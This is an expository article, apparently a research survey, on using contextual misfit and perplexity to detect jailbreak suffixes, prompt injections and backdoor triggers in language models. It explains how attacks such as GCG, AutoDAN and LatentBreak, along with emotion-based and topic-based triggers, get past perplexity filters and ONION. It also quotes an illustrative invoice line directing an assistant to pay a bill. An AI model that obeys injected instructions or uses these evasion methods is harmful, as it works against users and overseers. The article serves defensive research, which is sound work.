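# Contextual incongruity as a sign of adversarial inputs, and its limits

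## What does it mean for an input not to fit its context?

Contextual incongruity, or misfit, is how unexpected a piece of content is given what surrounds it, such as the neighbouring text, the current task, the sender, or the scene in a photograph. People who defend computer systems use it as a warning sign of adversarial input, which is content designed to make a system or a person do something that the system's owner, or the person, would not want. They use it because nobody can list future attacks in advance, but most organisations have many ordinary emails, prompts or images, and a program can learn what those look like and flag whatever differs.

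The approach comes from anomaly detection, which Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar describe in *Anomaly Detection* (2009) as finding patterns in data that "do not conform to expected behavior". Statisticians began studying the problem in the nineteenth century, and such methods are now used by banks on card payments and by network operators on traffic. Researchers also apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

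### Five kinds of adversarial input

Adversarial inputs differ in who supplies them and in who, or what, reads them. A jailbreak suffix is text that a user adds to a request to make a model answer what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, the user might follow a question with a string of twenty word fragments, brackets and exclamation marks that no person would type. The user is the attacker, and the model is the only reader.

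A backdoor trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour an attacker planted in the model during training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the attacker chose. They add that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because otherwise the planted behaviour would keep appearing and users would grow suspicious. This attack therefore requires an input that is at least somewhat unusual.

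Phishing targets people. For example, a sender might pose as a parcel service with an undeliverable package and ask the recipient to sign in through a link. A mail filter usually scans the message first, and the recipient sees it only if it gets through.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of bread recipes, where an attacker has added a line instructing AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of flour. The user never typed that line and may never see it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker is a third party and that the user is often the one harmed.

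Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking content, such as a holiday letter in which the first letters of the lines spell a name. An accomplice knows where to look for the name, but the letter should look ordinary to a censor or monitoring program. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. The payload is the part of an adversarial input that carries the attacker's effect or message. It is the hidden name in the holiday letter and the line about flour in the bread example.

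### From a picture of normal to a decision

A misfit detector compares each new input with a reference model of normal content and produces a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the system blocks the input, deletes part of it, or passes it to a person.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a detector of this kind for images. Earlier work had shown that graffiti or stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier report a speed limit sign. But a stop sign stands at a junction, among zebra stripes and street nameplates, where a speed limit sign would look out of place. For each category of object, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and does so well only for the kind of data it was trained on. The input describes the object's appearance and its relations to the rest of the scene. When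 the classifier reports a speed limit sign, the detector passes this description to the speed-limit autoencoder. If the object is actually a stop sign, the autoencoder reconstructs the description poorly, and the detector uses the size of the error as its score.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) takes a similar approach to text with a detector called CAD. CAD turns the user's query and the retrieved document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then removes one sentence and computes the embedding again. The difference between the two embeddings captures what the sentence adds to the query and document. A classifier uses this difference and an embedding of the sentence alone to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious. The system deletes every sentence whose probability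 is above a threshold before the AI assistant sees the document. CAD's classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as harmless sentences, whereas the image detector's autoencoders learn only from normal scenes, so CAD is not purely a misfit detector.

The usual way to pick the threshold is to look at harmless inputs. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, scored a set of them and chose a threshold that 99% fell below, so the detector should flag about one harmless input in a hundred. That rate holds only for inputs like the ones in the set.

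Someone also has to pick the context. Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies into three types, and the choice of context matters most for one of them:

- A *point anomaly* is odd against all the other data, like a card payment far above anything the customer has ever spent.
- A *contextual anomaly* is odd only where it occurs. A customer who spends $100 a week, and $1,000 in Christmas week, spends $1,000 in a week of July.
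- A *collective anomaly* is a group of items that are odd together although each is ordinary elsewhere, such as a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer in one computer's log.

*MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose detectors for time series, still uses this division. Among adversarial inputs, a string of gibberish is a point anomaly because it is odd in any context. The line about flour is a contextual anomaly, since it would be unremarkable in an advertisement. The holiday letter, if it is anomalous at all, is a collective anomaly, because every line reads normally and only the sequence of initials is unlikely. For Chandola and colleagues, context comes from the structure of the data, such as the order of readings in time, and the analyst has to specify it when stating the problem. The choice of context matters for text because a sentence can fit the paragraph around it and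 still clash with what the user asked for.

### Wording, subject and role

An input may not fit its context because its wording is improbable, as with a suffix of word fragments. Its subject can also be unrelated to the surrounding text, as when a paragraph on cryptocurrency appears in a bread recipe. Or its content can play a role it should not have, as when a bill contains instructions for the model reading it.

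A text can fit its context in wording and subject but not in role. Suppose a householder asks an assistant to list the month's bills, and the last line of the plumber's invoice says that the household's assistant should pay the amount today from the savings account. The sentence is fluent, and payment is a normal subject for an invoice. But an invoice is meant to state what somebody owes. It carries no authority to direct the householder's assistant, and the householder asked only for a list.

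Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well existing detectors catch this kind of misfit. They wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which either claimed that someone had already authorised the recipient's assistant to act or made a neutral request or remark. Neither version contained the stock phrases of known injections. Two widely used classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were given only the emails and did roughly as well as chance at telling the versions apart.

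That result is not very surprising, since the classifiers look for injection vocabulary and there was none to find. The more basic difficulty is that an input's role depends on facts outside the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, an email may request a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. Whether the request is appropriate depends on whether the department head did approve it, which can't be determined from the email's phrasing.

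### Perplexity, and why it gets diluted

The commonest score for wording is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula for a text of t tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token number i after the tokens before it. Each token contributes its surprise, −ln p, which is small for a likely token and large for an unlikely one. The formula averages the surprises and undoes the logarithm. With made-up probabilities for "The cat sat down":

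| Token | Probability | Surprise (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sat | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| down | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The surprises add up to 5.99 and average 1.50, so the perplexity is exp(1.50), or about 4.5. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. If "down" is replaced with a scrap of code with a probability of 0.00001, the surprise of that token is 11.5, which raises the average to 4.03 and the perplexity to 56.

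If the same scrap appears in a 400-token text whose other 399 tokens are as predictable as the original sentence, the perplexity of the whole text rises only from 4.47 to 4.59, too little for any sensible threshold to catch. A ten-token window around the scrap, scored by itself, has a perplexity of about 12. If the 400 tokens include a suffix of twenty such scraps, the overall perplexity is about 7, but a ten-token window entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of 100,000.

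This is why Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried a filter that cuts the prompt into ten-token chunks and flags it if any chunk scores too high. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes scoring only the part that an outsider controls, such as a retrieved email. However, the chunk filter of Jain and colleagues flagged more ordinary instructions than the filter that scored whole prompts, 8.9% against 6.3% when averaged over five models.

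Perplexity is much better at detecting unusual wording than other kinds of mismatch. A change of subject raises perplexity at the point of change, but the effect tends to fade because the model uses the new subject's opening words to predict later tokens. The plumber's last line would barely raise it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable, so a value is meaningless without the name of the model that produced it.

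### How to tell whether a detector works

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For a detector that protects a working system, researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. They also report clean utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly with the defence running and no attack present.

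Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues' image detector exceeded 0.95 in most tests. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, and its successor scored 0.59.

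A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless. If every attack scores higher than 90% of harmless inputs but lower than the other 10%, the AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches no attacks.

All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. A static attack is fixed in advance, regardless of the defence, while an adaptive attack is revised using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with little knowledge, who cannot see the detector or its threshold but can try injections on the defended assistant and observe the results. Jain and colleagues tested an attacker with complete knowledge. Their windowed filter caught every suffix made without regard to it. They then set the program that generates the suffixes to optimise for low perplexity as well, and about a fifth got through at the strongest setting that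 still left the attack useful. A detection rate measured on static attacks therefore applies to attackers who do not know about the detector.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

A misfit score measures surprise, and the defender wants to know about intent. The two come apart in both directions.

Plenty of harmless text is surprising to a language model. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,045, so the typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2, found that code, mathematics, misspellings and non-English words could all give short harmless prompts high perplexity, and that some harmless prompts had ten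 times the perplexity of the machine-made attacks.

Malicious text can be unsurprising. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, and it caught nearly all the machine-generated suffixes in their test set. The set also included 23 jailbreaks that people had written in ordinary prose, and the classifier missed all of them. For some ways of hiding messages, theorists have proved that no detector can do better than guessing.

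Detectors can also miss attacks by a wide margin. Biswas ran three released injection detectors, which score an input's probability of being an attack, on instructions embedded in emails and tables. All three confidently passed mildly worded instructions, such as requests to answer in another language or in reversed text. In every set of attacks in the study, the attacks a detector missed had an average score of 0.01 or less. Lowering the detection threshold would help little, because harmless documents also score near zero.

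## Does improbable wording expose machine-made jailbreak suffixes?

Improbable wording still exposes the suffixes that the first successful automated search produced in 2023. But later searches produce suffixes and reworded requests that read like ordinary English, and many of those get past a perplexity filter.

### Why the first search produced gibberish

Andy Zou and colleagues published the search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. Until then, people had written most jailbreaks by hand. GCG runs on an open model, whose internal calculations the attacker can read. It adds a placeholder, such as twenty exclamation marks, after the forbidden request, then swaps tokens one at a time. It keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Jain and colleagues ran 500 rounds to produce suffixes of twenty tokens. Some GCG suffixes also worked on models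 that weren't used in the search, including ChatGPT.

This search procedure does not reward readable text, and *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives that as the reason the suffixes have no meaning. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different twenty-token strings, and only a tiny share of them are readable. A search that ignores readability therefore has practically no chance of ending on a readable one.

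In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the perplexity of GCG suffixes, which indicates how improbable a model rates them. Suffixes made for Vicuna, an open chatbot model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, had an average perplexity of 287,884. Blind guessing among those tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so Vicuna assigned these suffixes a lower probability than blind guessing would.

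There is a mathematical reason why a perplexity filter works so well on such strings. Suppose a defender has to decide whether n tokens came from the reference model or from random draws out of a vocabulary of V tokens. Random draws produce any particular string with probability V⁻ⁿ. The reference model produces it with the product of its token probabilities, which equals PPL⁻ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is

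ln(V⁻ⁿ / PPL⁻ⁿ) = n × (ln PPL − ln V)

For a given length, this ratio increases with perplexity. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on such a ratio catches as many random strings as any test can at a given false positive rate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) therefore calls perplexity the optimal statistic for this test. GCG suffixes are not truly random, but they are close enough for the test to work. The lemma does not give this guarantee for attacks whose tokens look as if the reference model had written them.

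### The perplexity filters of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to make 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests and scored each whole prompt with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the prompts they counted as real attacks scored above 200. The prompts they excluded still ended with the placeholder, a row of twenty exclamation marks, and scored below 18. Such a row looks strange to a person, but after the first few marks GPT-2 gives a high probability to each one that follows.

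Their classifier also used prompt length because a suffix makes a prompt longer, whereas the harmless prompts with extremely high perplexity were often just a word or short phrase. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set.

Jain and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on five open models. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded in 96% of attempts on Guanaco, the most vulnerable model, and 4% on ChatGLM, the most resistant. At most 1% of the suffixed prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter. But the windowed filter wrongly flagged 9% of harmless prompts on average, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the reference model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered refusing so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

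The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity among a list of harmful requests without suffixes. Every request on the list therefore passed by design, because the filter was meant only to catch suffixes. The model's own training had to deal with the plainly worded requests.

### Does fluency weaken an attack?

Jain and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that gave low perplexity a tenth of the weight in GCG's search. About a fifth of the resulting suffixes passed the windowed filter, and almost all passed the whole-prompt filter. But requests with these suffixes succeeded about as often as the same requests without them, and giving low perplexity more weight weakened the attack further.

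At the same weight, ten-token suffixes succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 32% for twenty-token ones. The shorter suffixes also passed the windowed filter more often (32% against 17%).

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter was hard to evade with the search methods available. They contrasted this with image recognition, where researchers had broken the detectors proposed so far and an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with tokens. They left it to future research to determine whether a better search would overcome this obstacle.

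Zhu and colleagues answered it within the year. They gave two reasons why GCG struggled to produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective. First, GCG edits a string of fixed length, and changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. Second, the number of natural continuations varies from word to word. Many read naturally after "by", but after "by inject" almost the only one is "ing". Their method, AutoDAN, writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model would, and weighs both fluency and the attack's goal at each token. It chooses the token that best serves the attack when many would read well, and the fluent one when there is only one.

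The suffixes that AutoDAN produced on Vicuna had a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary user prompts was 126. Zhu and colleagues set their filter's threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts. With the filter running, GCG's success rate on Vicuna dropped from 96% to zero. A version of GCG that also optimised for low perplexity succeeded 21% of the time. AutoDAN's success rate was 88%, the same as without the filter. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

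Fluency did little to weaken AutoDAN's attacks on Vicuna, and it made them more effective on other models. When Zhu and colleagues tried the suffixes developed on Vicuna against GPT-3.5, with its provider's content filters in place, AutoDAN succeeded in 59% of attempts and GCG in 13%. On GPT-4, the rates were 29% and zero. Many of the readable suffixes resembled human jailbreaks, for example by moving the request into a fictional setting, although the search used no human examples.

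These results are for models from 2023. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the reply did not open with a known refusal phrase, which by their own check overstated success on Vicuna by about ten percentage points. Their filter also averaged perplexity over the whole suffix, so the test does not show whether a short window would have caught a local spike. The results do show that the trade-off between fluency and attack strength in Jain and colleagues' test came largely from how GCG searches for suffixes.

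Newer attacks also produce more fluent suffixes, which can get past perplexity filters. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its suffixes, compared with 29,885 for GCG's, averaged over three Qwen models. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a perplexity filter on Llama 3 cut GCG's success rate to zero, while a newer attack with short, fluent suffixes still succeeded 87% of the time.

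### One fluency limit for every attack

Such comparisons are hard to combine because each study measures perplexity with a different language model and sets its own threshold. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* replaces the language model with a table of counts from a trillion tokens of text. The method estimates how likely one word is to follow another by dividing the pair's count by the first word's count. If "bread" occurred 1,000 times and "bread recipe" 50 times, "recipe" would have a probability of 0.05 after "bread". The method then computes perplexity from these probabilities with the usual formula. The score doesn't depend on the model under attack, and an analyst can trace a high value to the word pairs that caused it.

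The study applied one limit of this kind to several well-known attacks. The original GCG failed because the filter removed its suffixes. Attacks that the researchers adapted to stay within the limit lost little strength. Adapted token searches, the family that includes GCG, even did better than attacks in which a second language model writes the jailbreak. The effective attacks still relied on rare word pairs, including some typical of computer code or Reddit. The limit had to allow those pairs because harmless users write them too.

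A rough calculation helps explain why the adapted attacks lost so little. If a fluency limit rules out all but 100 of the 32,000 tokens at each of twenty positions, 10^40 suffixes are still permitted. The limit removes nearly all the strings GCG would otherwise end on, but it leaves plenty to search.

### Sliding windows and reworded requests

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter filter. Jain and colleagues had cut the prompt into fixed chunks, so a burst of odd tokens could straddle two chunks without raising the perplexity of either very much. The stricter filter moved a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and used the highest perplexity. Its threshold was set so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts, or three, exceeded it. Those 600 prompts all came from datasets of instructions for chat models, so the false-positive rate in real traffic, with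 its typos and pasted code, could be a good deal higher.

The researchers tested the filter on 159 harmful requests and thirteen models. GCG's success rate fell to zero on every model. The success rates of two other suffix attacks fell to about 3% or less, except on a small Llama model, where one of them fell only from 8.2% to 7.6%. The success rate of AutoDAN, a method that evolves long role-play templates, also fell to zero. It is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' method of the same name, which produces fluent suffixes and was not tested here.

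Mura and colleagues' own attack, LatentBreak, adds no suffix. It replaces words in the request with near-synonyms chosen to move the model's internal representation of the request towards those of harmless requests. A second model checks that the meaning stays the same. The table compares LatentBreak with PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first without the filter and then with it.

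| Model | Request unchanged | GCG | PAIR | TAP | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34 → 34 | 90 → 0 | 66 → 19 | 70 → 15 | 75 → 67 |
| Qwen-7B | 43 → 43 | 79 → 0 | 57 → 19 | 70 → 20 | 87 → 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 3 | 5 → 2 | 11 → 8 |
| R2D2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 57 → 21 | 79 → 19 | 22 → 21 |

PAIR and TAP rewrite harmful requests in fluent English, but this filter still cut their success rates by more than half on every model in the table. Their prompts were over five times as long as the original requests, and a longer prompt has more windows, any one of which can set off the filter. On Vicuna and Qwen, with the filter in place, sending the original request unchanged worked more often than using PAIR or TAP.

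LatentBreak lost little effectiveness against the filter because it made only small changes to each request. On most models its prompts were between 6% and 33% longer than the originals, and they were about as hard for the filter to tell from harmless prompts as the unchanged requests were. The attack doesn't try to minimise perplexity, but a short harmful request is already normal English, and swapping a few words for synonyms keeps it that way.

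The attack requires access to the model's internal representations, and Mura and colleagues did not test whether its prompts work on models that the attacker can't inspect. It was also much weaker against some models than others. With the filter on, it succeeded in 9% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and in 5% on a Llama 3 model specially trained to interrupt harmful output.

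### Fluent jailbreaks in 2026

In LatentBreak a program picks the words, whereas Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks for *Breaking the Assumptions*, most of them from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts include role-play scenarios, invented personas and hypothetical questions. The researchers ran them against six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and scored them with a perplexity detector at five thresholds. Although nobody had adapted the prompts to the detector, it flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

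The 346 successes probably represent only about 70 distinct pairings of a prompt with a model, because each prompt appears five times for each model, once per threshold. The success rates for the individual models imply that about 260 of the 346 came from IBM's Granite 4.1 and 55 from Microsoft's Phi-4. OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused every prompt, so the detector's failure to flag prompts made no difference for them.

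The zero result has weaknesses too. Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a perplexity filter was almost certain to miss them. They didn't test their detector on GCG suffixes, so they didn't confirm that it flags attacks it should catch. The detector also differs from the Alon and Kamfonas classifier it is based on, and it has a second rule, using a ratio of tokens, that filtered out 803 other records. The zero applies only to the perplexity check. Still, it is consistent with the failure of Alon and Kamfonas's classifier on human-written jailbreaks.

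Pratap and colleagues go further and describe the boundary as inverted, with attacks scoring at or below harmless text. They report no perplexity measurements for harmless prompts, so their data can't establish that. Better evidence comes from a different kind of attack. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examines documents planted in the collection that a question-answering system searches, with the aim of making its answers useless. The researchers compared the perplexity of planted and clean passages in three collections:

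- In a collection of general questions, the AUROC was 0.548, hardly better than chance.
- In a collection of questions that require facts from several passages, it was 0.760.
- In a collection of financial texts, it was 0.197. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the clean ones.

An AUROC of 0.197 means that a clean passage scored higher than a planted one about four times in five. A defender could flag low perplexity instead of high, but the filter would then remove the most fluent legitimate passages.

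### Looking for a lasting change

A fluent suffix can still differ from the request before it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector for that difference. It uses entropy, the language model's uncertainty about the next token before reading it, which is high when many continuations are plausible. An attacker can keep perplexity down by choosing likely words, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy often rises where the suffix begins and stays up.

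The detector first measures the normal level and spread of entropy on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator gives the model. It then expresses the entropy at each of the user's tokens as a number of standard deviations above or below normal, z, and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The constant k is an allowance for small fluctuations, and the detector raises an alarm when the running total W passes a threshold. W cannot fall below zero, and the negative values that follow an isolated spike soon cancel it. For example, if k is zero and the values are 2.0, −1.2 and −1.5, W goes from 2.0 to 0.8 and then to 0. Twenty tokens in a row at only 0.8 would bring it from 0 to 16. The statistician E. S. Page proposed this procedure, known as CUSUM, in 1954 for continuous inspection.

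A windowed perplexity filter responds to the most improbable passage, which in a harmless prompt may be a rare name or a line of code. CUSUM responds to many slightly unusual tokens in a row, so it is suited to detecting fluent, optimised suffixes added to a request. It is less suited to detecting an attack like LatentBreak, which replaces a few words across the request with synonyms and adds no suffix where a change could begin.

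### What does a perplexity filter actually detect?

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* provides a useful test of the filter, using harmless strings that come from the same kind of search as GCG's suffixes. A company that releases a model can prepare fingerprints, which are odd queries to which only its own model gives a particular reply, so that it can later prove that somebody else's product is a copy. One scheme, RoFL, finds these queries with a search based on GCG. When the researchers scored 128 RoFL fingerprints and a sample of real user queries with a small Llama model, perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly, even though the fingerprints ask for nothing dangerous. In this setting, the person running the filter has taken the model and wants to block the owner's test.

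Harmful requests in plain words, by contrast, passed Jain and colleagues' filter by design, and in Mura and colleagues' tests the filter barely changed the success rate of such requests. High perplexity results from a search that ignores readability, and it is weak evidence of what the text is for.

The filter can still be worth running because it takes little compute and stops anyone who uses published GCG code without modification. To catch the fluent attacks as well, a defender has to examine something other than wording. *Logit-Gap Steering* tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads the model's reply and judges whether it is harmful, on thirteen models. With eight suffixes available for each request, the classifier cut GCG's success rate from 65% to 9% and that of the fluent suffixes from 77% to 18%.

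## Do backdoor triggers stand out from the text around them?

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, then trains the model to respond to it, so almost any feature of a text can serve as the trigger. A jailbreak suffix is more limited in what it can look like because it has to work on a model that somebody else trained. The best-known early backdoor triggers were odd words, which a simple check can often find. Later triggers include topics, moods and sentence structures, which mostly get past checks on wording.

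The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some ordinary examples and replaces each correct answer with the one the attacker wants. A model trained on the mixture learns its normal task from the clean examples and an extra rule from the poisoned ones. In a classifier of film reviews, the rule might be that any review containing "cf" is positive. A small share of poisoned data can be enough. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 364 of about 36,400 training instructions, or about 1%.

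The attacker can slip such examples into data that other people train on, or publish a model that is already poisoned. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 311 LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that fit a language model to a task. For 89% of them, the training data was not fully public. Someone who downloads an adapter therefore usually can't search its data for poison and has to examine the inputs or the model instead.

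Rare words such as "cf" suited attackers because a trigger must rarely appear in ordinary use. These words are also nearly absent from clean data, so further training on clean data gives the model few examples that would overwrite the backdoor. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) notes that models with rare-word backdoors remained compromised after such training.

### Removing one word at a time

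A word that nobody uses is easy to spot in a normal sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this, which works in four steps:

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀.
2. The program deletes one word and computes the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ. It repeats this for every word.
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is high if the sentence reads much better without it.
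4. The program deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

Take the sentence "The soup was cf good", and suppose that a language model gives its five words probabilities of 0.20, 0.02, 0.40, 0.00001 and 0.01. The perplexity is 91. Without "cf", the word "good" directly follows "was" and its probability rises to 0.10, so the perplexity drops to 9. Deleting "The" or "soup" makes the next word much less likely (0.001). The scores are then:

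| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 398 | −307 |
| soup | 473 | −382 |
| was | 224 | −133 |
| cf | 9 | 82 |
| good | 89 | 2 |

With a threshold of 10, ONION would delete only "cf". Qi and colleagues suggest a threshold of zero when there are no normal sentences to tune it on, but ONION would then also delete "good", the only word that expresses the verdict.

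Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or a sentence, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one. They looked most closely at an attack that inserts one rare word into a film review. ONION deleted the trigger from 76% of the poisoned reviews. The attack worked on 18% of those reviews and on all of the remaining 24%, which kept the trigger.

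Some ordinary words look as suspicious as triggers. The trigger "mb" had a suspicion score of 86.88 in one review, while "soccer" scored 86.90 in a harmless one, so any threshold low enough to delete that trigger would also delete "soccer". ONION removed an average of 0.63 words from each harmless review. This did little damage because whether a film review is positive or negative seldom depends on one unusual word, but losing a name or a number could ruin a question or an instruction.

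### Triggers with no word out of place

ONION was already weaker against inserted sentences than against inserted words. On film reviews, it cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on the classifier BERT from 100% to 40%, but it cut the success rate of a sentence attack only to 76%. *RAP* (2021) explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text. Deleting one word from a trigger such as "I watched this 3D movie" also leaves most of the trigger in place and usually makes it read worse, so no single word gets a high score.

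Other attackers rewrite the whole sentence instead of inserting anything into it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes such attacks, in which the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. For example, "The soup was good" might become "When we tried the soup, it was good", with the opening clause as the trigger. Every word in the new sentence fits its context, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged that ONION would struggle with such triggers. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested ONION on triggers that preserve a sentence's grammatical structure, in models that turn one text into another. ONION missed far more of the poisoned sentences than it caught.

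Liu and colleagues used emotion as the trigger. They sorted moods into four types, by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or excited, and had a language model rewrite instructions in one of these moods without changing the task. The rewritten instructions share no word or structure, but models represent emotional and neutral texts differently, and the backdoor can respond to that difference. On a news classification task, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time after ONION filtered the inputs.

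When a backdoor's trigger is an angry tone, a reader would notice the anger, but it is weak evidence of an attack because many ordinary users are angry. Those users could also set off the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues measured accidental activation in four adapters. Two had a fixed sentence as the trigger, and two had a topic, such as a particular politician. On inputs with only part of the trigger or none of it, the sentence backdoors activated 7% and 18% of the time, and the topic backdoors about 34% of the time. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, since ordinary text contains fewer near-misses. Still, a trigger that blends in is harder to keep secret, because people who don't know about it may set it off and see the model misbehave.

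ONION flagged none of the inputs with topic triggers and only 5.3% and 3.4% of those with the two sentence triggers.

### What people notice

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could do better. For each of the four backdoors, 34 students saw five inputs, one of which contained the trigger. Judging only by how natural each input read, they picked the one they thought was backdoored. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

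The students did worse than that on both topic triggers, but 33 of the 34 identified the trigger that ONION had caught in only 3.4% of inputs. This trigger was a demand in capital letters to see private details, placed at the end of a passage about a property contract. Its words follow each other normally, so deleting any one of them doesn't make the text read much more naturally. But the students could see that the whole sentence had nothing to do with the contract.

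The researchers then reworded both sentence triggers to suit their surroundings. Only 15 students now picked out the contract trigger, still more than twice the rate of guessing, and 8 picked out the other. The attack success rates hardly changed, going from 82% to 80% for the contract trigger and from 93% to 94% for the other. The attack therefore worked without the mismatch that people had noticed.

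People probably spot triggers less often in ordinary reading than they did in this test. The students knew they were looking for a trigger and had four clean inputs to compare it with, whereas someone skimming a document at work has neither advantage.

### Looking inside the model

For a backdoor to work, the model has to react to the trigger, however ordinary it looks, and a defender with access to the model can record the calculations behind that reaction. A text filter compares an input with ordinary language, where politicians and angry people are common, so a trigger involving either may not stand out. A defender who inspects the model can instead compare its reaction to the input with its reactions to ordinary prompts.

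*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained language models to switch from English to French or German when a fixed sequence appeared. It then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, turned this idea into a detector for poisoned LoRA adapters. An adapter attaches to the base model at many points. At each point it compresses the model's activity into a short list of numbers, and LoRAScan measures how large these numbers are for every token in the prompt. If M is the largest value for any token and ā is the average over all tokens, the score at that point is

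s = M × ln(1 + M/ā)

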